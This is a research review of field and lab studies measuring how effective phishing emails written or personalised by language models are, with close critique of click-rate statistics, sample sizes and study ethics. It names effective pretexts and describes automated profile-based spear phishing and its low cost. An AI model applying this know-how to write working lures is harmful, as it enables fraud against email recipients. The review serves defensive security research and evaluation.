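# How well large language models write phishing content, and which kinds of lure have been tested

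## What counts as phishing, and how is a model's ability to write it measured?

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker tricks someone into clicking a link, giving up information or paying, usually by posing as a person or organisation the victim trusts. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) traces the practice to at least 1995 and the word to 1996. Official definitions tend to be narrower. Most definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, concern the theft of sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, under a false identity. Researchers usually also count messages that only try to get a click, because a click can be enough to install malicious software.

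Researchers have tested whether large language models can write phishing emails, text messages and phone scripts, as well as fake login pages. Such a test needs to define what the model has to produce and include a way to judge whether the result would work.

An invented phishing message might read, "Your library card has expired. Renew it by Friday to keep your loans", followed by a link. Researchers call a message like this a lure, and they use the same word for a fake web page. The pretext is the cover story, here a notice from the library about an expired card. The requested action is the renewal. The deadline and the threatened loss of loans form the persuasive cue, which discourages the reader from stopping to check. The link gives the reader a way to act, and other lures use a phone number, an attachment or a QR code instead. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues), a survey of the field that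 includes work published in 2026, divides phishing text in much the same way.

A lure can be an email, web page, text message (smishing), voice call (vishing) or QR code (quishing). Lures also differ in pretext, from expired passwords to conference invitations, and in how closely the attacker tailors them to the recipient. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing tailors each message to one person. Some lures fall between the two and target a group, such as the staff of one university.

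Personalisation made phishing more effective long before language models. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe an earlier study in which Jagatic and colleagues sent people an email that seemed to come from a close friend. Over 70% of the recipients entered their login details, compared with 15% of a control group whose email came from a fictitious stranger at their own domain. A study that compares a model's personalised email with a person's generic one therefore changes both the writer and the personalisation, so its result can't show which caused the difference.

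### Why refusal is hard

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text one fragment at a time. Developers train it further to follow instructions, which turns it into a chatbot. A vision-language model also accepts images, so a user can show it a screenshot of a web page and ask for a description or for code that produces a similar page.

A library's genuine reminder and a fraudulent copy of it are almost the same writing task for a model. The wording can be identical. The differences are who sends the message and where the link leads, and neither appears in the text. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The malicious part is the page or attachment, which the model never receives. By their argument, a developer who wanted a model to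 refuse all phishing would have to make it refuse to write emails, including marketing emails. They would put the main defences where the link is visible, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

The argument is strongest for requests like the library notice and weaker when the user states the purpose outright, because the model then has the context it needs to decline. A reply essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, takes this middle position in general terms, placing some safeguards inside the model and others in the system around it. Refusals and quality therefore need to be measured separately, because a model that declines nine requests in ten may write an excellent lure on the tenth.

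### Measures of quality, from weak to strong

The easiest test of a lure needs no human participants. A researcher compares the model's text with a collection of known phishing messages, either by counting shared words or by running a classifier trained on those messages. A high score shows that the text resembles known phishing, but not that it would fool anyone. Close resemblance could even make a lure less effective, since filters and recipients have already encountered the known messages.

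Judges, who may be security specialists, volunteers or another language model, either rate how convincing a message looks or sort a set of messages into real and fake. Sorting results can mislead, because a participant who calls everything fake catches every phishing email. In March 2005 the company Mailfrontier reported that people correctly identified 83% of phishing emails but only 52% of legitimate ones, and it concluded that people in doubt assume an email is fake. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz disagreed, arguing that the figures showed only that people become suspicious when they know they are being tested.

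*Phishing for the Truth* tested whether people handle phishing differently when they know a study is about it. In a role-play, 117 participants each managed 50 emails, and the experimenters told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed half took longer and handled the phishing emails significantly better because they were better at telling real emails from fake ones, not because they were suspicious of everything. A lure that fails to fool alert judges might therefore still fool people who are busy with their email. Tests can also overestimate a lure, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating convincing text as evidence of effective phishing.

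Researchers can also ask people whether they would click, which measures stated intention rather than behaviour. In *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues (2020) compared the survey answers of 397 hospital employees with records of who had clicked on a simulated phishing email about six weeks earlier. Stated intention to follow security policy had no significant relation to clicking, but busier staff clicked more. This is only indirect evidence about intended clicks, because the survey asked about policy in general rather than that email, and the analysis included only about 13% of the staff approached. It is still a good reason not to treat intended clicks as forecasts. Role-play adds a further distortion, because participants handling an invented character's mailbox risk nothing by clicking.

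To observe clicks, researchers have to send real messages to real inboxes. In *Vision*, a 2025 position paper, Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues write that people in field studies see the lure amid distractions and other work, which laboratory scenarios lack, but that the researcher learns little about why any one person clicked.

A click rate also depends on both the strength of the lure and the wariness of the people who receive it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reported data on 648 organisations and 123,692 users from Pistachio, a company that runs simulated phishing for employers. Clicking rose over the first six months of the training programmes and then fell. But at six months, half of the simulations were classed as "hard", and users were receiving an average of 3.5 simulations each, up from 2.6 at three months. The groups measured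 at each stage also overlapped but were not identical, so the rise in clicks doesn't necessarily mean that staff became more gullible. Measuring staff wariness requires lures of constant difficulty, while measuring a model's ability requires comparable groups of recipients, ideally assigned at random to lures from different authors.

The strongest measure in regular use is whether the recipient types a password into a fake page. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, ran an experiment on 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry. In the control group, about a third clicked on the simulated phishing email and 22% gave a password. About one in three of those who clicked did not give a password, so counting every click as a lost password would have overstated the number lost by about half.

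Even a password that someone types in may be fake. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-running company study, the employer neither stored the passwords nor checked whether they were correct. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another company study, also did not establish whether entries were real, so a suspicious employee who types nonsense to see what happens counts as a victim. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz avoided this problem in a test on an online auction site, where recipients could reply only after logging in at the genuine site. A reply proved that the person had entered valid details, which the researchers never saw. They measured a success rate of 11%.

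None of these measures includes what the other recipients do. One person who reports a message gives the security team a chance to remove it from everyone else's inbox, so even a lure that draws many clicks can be removed quickly. In the Pistachio data that Pogorelec describes, users at the twelve-month stage made 1.8 reports for every click.

### Sample sizes and denominators

Suppose that 20 people out of 100 click on a lure, and that in a larger test 200 out of 1,000 do. Both rates are 20%, but they are not equally informative. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, is about 13 to 29% in the small test and about 18 to 23% in the large one. (The "95%" describes the method: over many repeated samples, intervals built this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.)

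A rough interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the observed rate, p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people. For a 20% rate, it is 4 percentage points with 100 people and about 1.3 with 1,000. Because n is under a square root, ten times as many people make the interval only about three times narrower. The ranges above use a slightly better formula, Wilson's, so they are not quite symmetrical around 20%.

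Comparisons between click rates are even less certain. If a model's email draws 30 clicks from 100 people and a human's draws 20 from another 100, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22. The model could be much better than the human or no better. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a field experiment in a hospital, the researchers took a sensible precaution. They decided beforehand that a comparison of clicks among 819 people would be their only confirmatory test, and they treated everything from a survey of 62 people as exploratory.

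Readers often cannot calculate an effect size and its confidence interval for themselves. Of the 82 studies that Baki and Verma reviewed, 45 did not report enough data to do so, often because they left out group sizes. Baki and Verma searched the literature in February 2020, so their count describes the older research that work with language models builds on.

The formula also assumes that people click independently, but coworkers talk to each other. Baillon and colleagues therefore assigned treatments to 184 whole work units rather than to individuals. One division of the ministry still posted an online notice that the first test email was fake, and employees in the control group received the notice too.

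Then there is the question of what to divide by. Imagine a campaign that produces 80 clicks, each from a different person:

| Denominator | Number | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages sent | 1,000 | 8% |
| Messages delivered | 800 | 10% |
| Messages opened | 400 | 20% |

All three rates are correct. *Users really do respond to smishing* (2022), an experiment with text messages, listed attempted, sent, undelivered and delivered messages separately and based its rates only on delivered messages, which makes them easy to interpret. "Opened" is the least reliable denominator for email. Researchers usually detect an opening with a tracking pixel, a tiny image that sends a signal when it loads. Some people's email programs block images, so some openings are missed, which shrinks the denominator and inflates the rate. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) addressed this by testing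 whether the pixel worked for each participant before sending the phishing email.

Click rates also depend on whether they are counted per person or per message. If an employer sends everyone four lures and each gets a 10% click rate, the share of staff who click at least once could be anywhere from 10%, if the same people click every time, to 40%, if nobody clicks twice. If clicks are independent, it would be 34%. Pistachio's *Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) gives per-person rates, with the share of users who clicked at least once in a year ranging from 26% in design to 41% in construction. Comparing those figures with another study's rate for a single email would make them look misleadingly high.

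### How ethics rules move the numbers

Researchers may not launch a real attack to find out how well it works. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz pointed out that an experiment must not put participants at risk, but is accurate only if its success rate matches that of a real attack. Most safeguards raise or lower that rate.

Asking for consent in advance normally means telling people what the study is about, which makes them less likely to click. In the Dutch experiment, three information emails about phishing, the last sent twelve days before the test, cut clicks by 7 percentage points and password submissions by 6. A consent form on the day of the test might well have a larger effect.

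Some researchers therefore tell participants about the phishing test only after it is over. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, the experimenters let participants believe they had finished a survey, paid them, waited ten days and then sent the phishing email, obtaining informed consent afterwards. The text-message experiment recruited volunteers without mentioning that fraudulent-looking messages would follow. People who give a researcher their phone number may be more trusting than average, or more alert, so the measured rate could be too high or too low. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* had a waiver of consent and gave employees 60 days after the debriefing to withdraw. If those who fell for the test withdrew more often, out of embarrassment, the measured rate would be slightly too low.

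The employees in *Phishing in Organizations* did not give specific consent and were not debriefed, but they knew in general that their company sent simulated phishing. That knowledge presumably lowers the click rate a little. Many office workers know the same about their own employers, so the lower rate may be the realistic one for them.

Tests that use harmless landing pages, by contrast, overstate completed fraud. A page that does not check what people type counts nonsense as passwords. Harmless pages also cannot take money or break into accounts, so the tests leave out the later stages, when a victim might have second thoughts or a bank might step in.

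Limits on the lure tend to lower the click rate further. In 2015, Baillon and colleagues planted clues in the first of their emails, including a misspelt sender, a logo in the wrong colour and a form of address that the ministry does not use, to match the difficulty of phishing in circulation at the time. Language models seldom misspell words unless asked to, so click rates from such emails are a poor baseline for judging what models write.

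## How well do mass phishing emails written by language models work?

X-Force, IBM's security research group, ran an early field test in 2023. Its specialists used five prompts to get ChatGPT to write a phishing email, wrote another themselves and sent both to workers at a global healthcare company. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT's email had a click rate of 11% and the specialists' email 14%. ChatGPT's email took about five minutes to produce, whereas the specialists usually spend about 16 hours on one. The five minutes exclude the time spent experimenting to find the prompts, so a first attempt would save less time.

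The 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. VentureBeat gives the number of recipients as 800, but this could be the number for each email or the total for both. If each email went to 800 people, the 95% confidence interval for the specialists' lead runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. If each went to 400, it runs from about −1.6 to 7.6. Both intervals assume that the click rates are shares of emails sent, which VentureBeat does not specify. The specialists may have been no better than ChatGPT, or they may have drawn 50% more clicks.

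The two emails also used different lures. The specialists had found a blog post about the company's wellness programme, so they wrote a short staff survey about wellness and addressed each recipient by name. ChatGPT worked from questions about healthcare workers in general and wrote an email about career advancement with a long subject line. Recipients reported it more often than the specialists' email (59% against 51%). Stephanie Carruthers, who spoke for the IBM team, attributed the specialists' better result to the detail about the company, the recipient's name and the shorter subject line. If she is right, the test mostly compared an email based on research into the company with one that wasn't, and ChatGPT might have done as well if someone had given it the blog post.

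### One email per writer

When a study tests only one email from each writer, the difference in clicks depends on the writers' skill, how appealing the two pretexts are, and chance. Sending the emails to more people reduces only the effect of chance.

The pretext can greatly affect how many people fall for a phishing email. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* summarises a large training study in which 1.8% of employees fell for a lure about an Outlook password and 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found nearly as wide a range in a US university's monthly phishing exercises, which it followed from January to November 2023 and which covered about 9,000 staff by the end. People wrote all the emails until October. The click rate was 2.3% in August, when the pretexts were a password reset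 and a payment update, and 26.6% in October, when they were a supervisor's request for pictures and an urgent message from human resources.

These figures give a rough idea of how inaccurate a test with one email per writer can be. If click rates for different lures by the same writer have a standard deviation of s, and each writer contributes k lures, the choice of lures adds a standard error of s√(2/k) to the difference between the writers' click rates, however many people receive each email. Across the ten months of human-written emails at the university, s is about 7.3 percentage points. With one lure each, the standard error is about 10 points, more than three times the gap IBM found. Each writer would need about 27 lures to reduce it to 2 points.

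October is an outlier. Without it, s falls to about 3.9 points, but the standard error with one lure each would still be about 5.5 points. The estimate is also crude because the months differed in season and in how much training staff had received.

In November 2023 the university switched to emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The click rate fell from 26.6% in October to 16.7%, while the share of recipients who entered data on the fake page hardly changed (7.3% to 6.8%). Bethany and colleagues concluded from the data-entry rates that the two kinds of email had a similar impact.

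That conclusion doesn't follow, because the pretexts changed along with the writer. GPT-4 wrote two versions of a supervisor's request for holiday party ideas and an announcement of new dining options. The party emails got clicks from 22.8% of recipients and the dining email from 4.0%. Only 6 of the 2,925 people who received the dining email entered any data. The gap between these emails, all written by the same model and sent in the same month, is much larger than the gap between the October and November totals.

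Whether the human or GPT-4 wrote the more effective email also depends on the measure. Among emails that seemed to come from a supervisor, the human-written one drew more clicks (37.5% against 22.8%), but GPT-4's led more people to enter data (10.0% against 7.7%). This may be partly because people expected different pages, since one email asked them to upload pictures and the other to fill in a spreadsheet. GPT-4's recipients in November may also have been warier, because most of them had presumably been through the October exercise, and the university had assigned training to those who entered data in it.

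### The same brief for both writers

The university's October and November emails imitated lateral phishing, in which an attacker takes over one account in an organisation and uses it to deceive the owner's colleagues. Such emails come from a genuine internal address, so some of the usual warning signs are missing. A real attack of this kind at the university earlier in 2023 affected seven accounts and took more than 2,000 staff hours to clean up.

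The same group then ran a much better comparison, again with lateral phishing, in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from identical briefs. The first email came from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development. The second came from an official university address and offered glasses for an approaching solar eclipse, which suggests the test took place in early 2024. The third came from an unfamiliar employee and offered a remote job. The university sent each of 9,129 employees one of the six emails.

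For two of the three pretexts, the writer made almost no difference to clicks. In the supervisor's email, 21.3% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's version and 21.7% on the professional's. For the job offer, the rates were 4.8% and 4.5%. GPT-4 did better with the eclipse email, which 10.3% of recipients clicked on, compared with 6.7% for the professional's version. Recipients were also more likely to enter data after getting GPT-4's version (4.2%, compared with 2.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in clicks is about 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. More people opened GPT-4's eclipse email, and more of those who opened it clicked.

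Across all three pretexts, 12.2% of the people sent GPT-4's emails clicked and 5.4% entered data, compared with 10.9% and 4.8% for the professional's emails. The paper reports the difference in clicks as statistically significant, but its test statistic of −1.84 falls short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 2.5 points in GPT-4's favour. GPT-4 therefore did at least about as well as the professional on these three tasks. The pretext affected clicks far more than the writer did. The supervisor's email drew four to five times as many clicks as the job offer.

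This is the best evidence of parity from these tests, but it has limits. The researchers lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, which isolates the effect of the wording. But deciding how personal or urgent to make a message is part of a writer's skill, so the editing may have removed some of the professional's advantage. The test also used only one professional, who wrote three emails. With 9,129 recipients, it measures the differences within these three pairs quite precisely, but three pairs are weak evidence about human writers in general.

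The internal sender address may also have obscured differences between the writers. The researchers sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the internal address had influenced them was 4.77, compared with 3.43 for the urgency of the message. If people responded mainly because they trusted the sender, a good writer and a mediocre one could get similar results. The supervisor's email fits this explanation, since it had the most trusted sender and almost identical click rates for the two writers. A sender outside the university would have to rely more on the text and would probably get fewer clicks with either version.

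### Opposite results in different companies

Weinz and colleagues (2025) tested phishing emails at three Central European companies between 24 April and 10 May 2024: a hospitality firm with fewer than 250 employees, a financial company with about 1,500 and a multinational manufacturer with more than 30,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered the free version of ChatGPT, used public information about each company to write an invitation to a staff survey. The researchers added images, logos and a button. For comparison, they wrote an email themselves telling recipients that their account was blocked until they set up multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password).

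At the financial company, 21.2% of those who received the model's survey email visited the fake login page and 10.0% submitted a password, compared with 2.1% and 1.6% for the blocked-account email. At the manufacturer, the blocked-account email was more effective, with 5.3% visiting the page and 3.0% submitting a password, compared with 2.8% and 1.4% for the survey email. The hospitality firm's results resembled the financial company's, but only 39 people there received either email.

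(These are shares of emails sent. Weinz and colleagues divide by emails opened instead, which raises the survey email's click rate at the financial company to 31.5%.)

The samples at the two larger companies are big enough to rule out chance for both gaps. But the gaps can't both be due to who wrote the emails, because the model's email did better at one company and the researchers' email did better at the other. Weinz and colleagues suggest that staff at the financial company already used multi-factor authentication, which would have made a request to set it up look odd. At the manufacturer, they suspect that one survey could not interest such a varied workforce. Some employees may have believed the invitation but not wanted to take part, so the click rate may understate how many people the email deceived. The manufacturer's emails were also in English and the others in German. Given these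 differences, the researchers sensibly did not run a statistical test comparing the two emails.

Across all three companies, the survey email got clicks from 3.4% of recipients and the blocked-account email from 5.2%. These pooled rates make the model look worse, even though it did better at two of the three companies, because about 97% of the recipients came from the manufacturer.

Employees were also less likely to report the model's email. At the financial company, 31% of recipients reported it, compared with 43% for the blocked-account email. At the manufacturer, the figures were 9% and 17%. IBM found the opposite. The difference may be because a survey looks less alarming than a blocked account, whoever writes it.

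In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues list 36,699 participants for this experiment, which is the number who received one of the two emails above. Another 34,610 emails replaced the button in the blocked-account email with a QR code, bringing the total to 71,309. The QR-code emails tested a way of delivering the link, and the model wrote none of their text.

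The QR code worked about as well as the button, although Weinz and colleagues expected it to do worse because scanning a code with a phone takes more effort. Among people who opened the emails, 7.8% followed the code and 8.0% pressed the button, and a test of equivalence put the true difference within 1 percentage point. However, 98% of the QR emails came from a separate exercise that the manufacturer ran in January 2024, three months before the button emails. That comparison was not randomised, and staff may have been more or less wary in January. The financial company did assign the two versions at random, but only 17 people there followed the code and 12 pressed the button, too few to show whether the two work equally well.

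People who followed the code may have been less willing or able to give a password. At the financial company, 6 of the 17 gave one, compared with 9 of the 12 who pressed the button. Weinz and colleagues point out that some employees may keep work passwords only on work computers.

Differences between workplaces also undermine comparisons across studies. GPT-4 drew clicks from 12.2% of recipients at the US university and GPT-3.5 from 2.8% at the manufacturer, but the audiences, senders and pretexts all differed, so these results don't show that GPT-4 writes better lures. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) notes that most research on phishing simulations covers a single organisation, sometimes only a university. The paper itself covers 68,743 simulated phishing emails in 36 organisations, but it studies the organisations rather than language models.

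### Parity with which humans?

The table compares the tests that reported click rates. Each cell gives the figure for model-written emails first, then the figure for human-written ones. All rates are shares of emails sent, though IBM's may be an exception.

| Test | Model | Human writer | Same pretext? | Emails sent | Clicks | Entered data or password |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
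| IBM X-Force, 2023 | ChatGPT | Phishing specialists | No | 800 each or in total | 11% / 14% | Not reported |
| Bethany and colleagues, October–November 2023 | GPT-4 | University security team, with researchers' advice | No | 8,995 / 8,856 | 16.7% / 26.6% | 6.8% / 7.3% |
| Bethany and colleagues, probably early 2024 | GPT-4 | Communications professional | Yes | 4,477 / 4,652 | 12.2% / 10.9% | 5.4% / 4.8% |
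| Weinz and colleagues, hospitality firm, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Researchers | No | 18 / 21 | 44% / 10% | 17% / 5% |
| Weinz and colleagues, financial company, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Researchers | No | 589 / 567 | 21.2% / 2.1% | 10.0% / 1.6% |
| Weinz and colleagues, manufacturer, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Researchers | No | 17,753 / 17,751 | 2.8% / 5.3% | 1.4% / 3.0% |

Only one of these tests gave both writers the same pretext, and it suggests that language models do about as well as a communications professional. Whether they match phishing specialists is unproven, because IBM's test was small and its specialists had better material. Old templates are a weaker benchmark, and Czybik and colleagues found that a generic GPT-4o email did about as well as an old template (3.7% against 4.1% of delivered emails). *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a study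 of 112 people, found click rates of 30–44% for GPT-4 emails and 19–28% for generic control emails.

Czybik and colleagues describe an experiment by Sniegowski with 23,743 recipients that used fine-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of a particular task. They report that the resulting emails often seemed more credible because they were relevant and polished, but they give no click rates, so their account adds little to the comparison. The gain in credibility is plausible, since fine-tuning on good examples could improve a lure's content as well as its style.

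The other study, by Olea and colleagues, asked 160 undergraduates for their impressions of phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues report that the students often took the model-written emails for legitimate, and conclude that such emails are good enough for a phishing campaign. The result is weak support for that conclusion unless we know how often the same students accepted phishing emails written by people.

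People also helped with the model's emails in the tests that reported click rates. IBM's specialists designed the prompts, the university's security team worked on them with the researchers, and Weinz and colleagues laid out the finished message. The results therefore describe how well a model works when used by someone who knows what makes a good lure. A novice might choose a poor pretext, and even a fluent message can do badly when its subject gives people no reason to click, as happened with GPT-4's dining email.

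## Does it work when the model tailors each email to its recipient?

Spear phishing used to take a lot of work because attackers had to research every target by hand. This was worth doing only for people with valuable accounts, and everyone else got the same generic message. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, argued that language models could remove this limit. Once a personal email takes little more work than a generic one, attackers can tailor emails to ordinary people too.

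Hazell measured the cost of tailoring phishing emails to British members of parliament. GPT-3.5 turned their Wikipedia pages into short biographies, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote emails addressed to more than 600 MPs. An email cost a fraction of a cent with GPT-3.5 and about 2 cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours. GPT-4 made more use of an MP's career and upbringing than GPT-3.5, although Hazell acknowledged that parts of the emails seemed exaggerated or contrived.

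Hazell never sent the emails, so the exercise shows that tailoring is cheap but doesn't show whether it fools anyone. MPs are also unusually easy to research, since each has an encyclopedia page. Some later studies also did not send the emails to the people they were written for. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, participants only rated emails built from public social media data.

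### Two field tests

Two research groups did send tailored emails to real inboxes, and they got very different click rates.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, used models from 2024 and tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers from universities. An automated tool searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from it. The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. One group got these emails as the model wrote them. Another got the model's emails after two of the researchers had checked them and, where they saw fit, edited them. A third got an email that the researchers wrote as phishing experts, and the control group got an adapted piece of real spam.

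Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. They ran small models that anyone can download on their own hardware. Starting from only an email address, the models summarised web search results, chose a suitable sender from a fixed list and wrote the email. The search found public information about 4,010 employees. Of these, 3,310 received an email tailored by the models and 100 received one tailored by a senior researcher. The other 600, and everyone without a public profile, received one of two generic emails.

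| Study | Email | People | Clicked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam (control) | About 25 | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by human experts | 24 | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Tailored by the model | About 25 | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Tailored by the model, checked by humans | About 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, human template | 1,918 | 4.1% |
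| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, GPT-4o | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by small models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by a human expert | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for their model-tailored emails, but they calculated it from emails sent, while their other headline rates use emails delivered. The comparable rate is 10.4% (330 clicks from 3,177 delivered emails).

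The two studies seem to conflict on how the model compares with human experts. The model matches them in one study, but in the other a human gets more than twice as many clicks as the model. Neither study shows how much of the gain over generic emails comes from the tailoring.

### Does tailoring almost triple the clicks?

Czybik and colleagues write that tailoring by a model "almost triples" the click rate compared with generic phishing, a 2.74-fold increase. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from their research institute, BIFOLD, gives the increase as "three times" in its headline and 2.4 times in its text.

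All these figures compare different kinds of people. Everyone who got a tailored email had a public profile, but about 85% of those who got a generic one had none. People who can be found with a search engine may have different jobs from their colleagues and use email differently. Generic emails also bounced more often when the recipient had no public profile, which suggests more of those accounts were out of use. Some of the accounts that accepted the email may have belonged to people who seldom checked their inboxes.

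The researchers anticipated this problem. They randomly chose 600 of the people with public profiles to receive the generic emails, and their appendix gives the results:

| Email to people with a public profile | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored by small models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, GPT-4o | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, human template | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

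Among comparable people, the tailored emails drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as GPT-4o's generic email and 2.1 times as many as the human template. Against the two generic emails combined, the ratio is 1.8 (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 2.5). The difference from GPT-4o's email alone falls just short of statistical significance (p is about 0.06 on the kind of test the researchers use for their main results). The researchers state at one point that the 2.74-fold increase applies to users with public information, but their own appendix contradicts this.

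Even the ratio of 1.8 does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the pretexts differed too. The human template was about a password for the university's file-sharing service, and GPT-4o's generic email invited people to a survey on internal communication. The tailored emails were mostly about conferences, seminars, possible collaborations and other academic matters. Academics may be more willing to click on an academic invitation than on a password notice, whether or not the invitation mentions their research. To test this, the researchers would have had to send the same untailored academic invitation to everyone in a comparable group.

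One comparison in the study by Heiding and colleagues comes close to this missing test. The human experts' email addressed recipients by name but offered everyone the same place on a cross-disciplinary research project. It did as well as emails the model built around each person's work and interests. Among students and researchers, one well-chosen pretext may provide most of the benefit of individual tailoring. Heiding and colleagues expect such an email to do worse with a more varied audience, which seems right.

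The control email is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of tailoring, because it was a weak lure in other ways. It advertised a research workshop that charged a fee, and the researchers had expected fewer than 5% of people to click. The volunteers' own explanations are better evidence that personal details matter. About 40% of those who answered in the two model groups said personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

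A smaller test had a similar result. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, found a substantially higher click rate for emails tailored by Gemini 2.5 Flash than for a generic one. But only 28 people received a tailored email and 27 the generic one, and they were not randomly assigned. The tailored emails went to volunteers from courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning, while the generic email went about three weeks later to engineering students on a list from the university's IT department.

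BIFOLD argues that the true effect of tailoring is probably larger than the German experiment found, because the models were simple and the staff had been both trained and warned. This is good reason to expect higher click rates elsewhere, but weaker reason to expect a higher ratio of clicks on tailored emails to clicks on generic ones, since training and warnings presumably reduce both. A better model might raise the ratio by improving the tailored emails, while GPT-4o had already written one of the generic ones.

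### Why did the people with the richest profiles click least?

Czybik and colleagues sorted people with public profiles into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the model had written about them. Longer profiles produced less convincing emails, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The last column of the table combines their two generic emails.

| Length of profile | Clicked on a tailored email | Clicked on a generic email |
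| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

For people with long profiles, tailoring seems to have achieved almost nothing.

Czybik and colleagues blame how the model handled the extra information. They measured how many words the profiles shared with the source material and with the finished emails. Models given little information tended to reuse the few facts they had, while those given a lot paraphrased more and drifted from the subject, which made the emails less concrete.

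The measurements give this explanation only weak support. The median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones. The most frequent words in the email hardly overlapped with those in the profile in 70% of emails based on long profiles and 65% of those based on short ones. Such small differences are unlikely to have halved the click rate. The share of words reused is also misleading, because a slightly smaller share of a much longer profile is more text. The long profiles had over 656 tokens (words or fragments of words), so 17% is at least 111 tokens, compared with at most 86 for 18% of a short profile, which had no more than 476. The emails to the most visible people may well have contained more personal detail.

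People with long profiles may also have differed from the others. They did not click less on the generic emails, which suggests that they were not warier of phishing in general, although 183 people are too few to rule that out. It would fit the data better if they were wary of only certain lures. Prominent academics, for example, get many unsolicited conference invitations, so they might ignore one more and still respond to a notice about their password. The researchers could not test this because they collected no information on people's jobs.

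Another possibility is that longer profiles contained more mistakes. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how details help or harm a lure. They asked 180 working adults in the US for their employer, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, varying how much of this information each one used. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one.

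Participants said they would click on 31.9% of the emails that GPT-4o wrote using only the recipient's workplace. Adding the recipient's name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding their duties left it at 36.3%. Adding a coworker and a project raised it to 43.0%, the only rate clearly different from the lowest. Every participant judged emails at all four levels of detail. Because they reported only whether they would click, the differences between levels are more informative than the rates.

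The kind of detail GPT-4o used seems to have mattered more than how much information it had. Of the 358 emails written with the most information, 300 had a named sender who mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would click on 47.3% of those. The published figures imply a rate of about 21% for the other 58, lower than for emails that used only the workplace. GPT-4o chose when to mention the coworker, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

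Participants also explained what made emails more or less convincing. They mentioned personal details or relevance to their work 329 times, and a third of these comments were negative. Some emails were too vague, and others were wrong, such as one that told a participant to bring lesson plans when their job didn't involve any.

Most of the details in that survey should have been accurate, because the participants had supplied them. A model that gathers information from the web can easily describe the wrong person. When Maroni tested an automated system on people with personal websites and blogs, the topic it chose suited its profile of the person in 85.5% of cases, but suited the real person in only 50.5%. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, 88% of profiles were accurate and sufficient, and 4% described the wrong person. However, their volunteers had stated their university and field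 when they signed up, which made them much easier to identify.

The models in the German experiment started with only an email address. Czybik and colleagues noticed that profiles sometimes blended people with similar names, but they did not report how often. If some profiles were long because they described several people, the extra detail would have made the emails based on them less credible. Checking a sample of profiles against the real employees would show whether this happened.

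### What does tailoring cost?

The German team spent about $120, mostly on renting computing power, to produce 4,010 tailored emails, or about 3 cents each. With one recipient in ten clicking, each click cost about 30 cents. The introduction to their paper gives a different figure of $150 for the 3,310 emails sent, which would be about 4.5 cents each.

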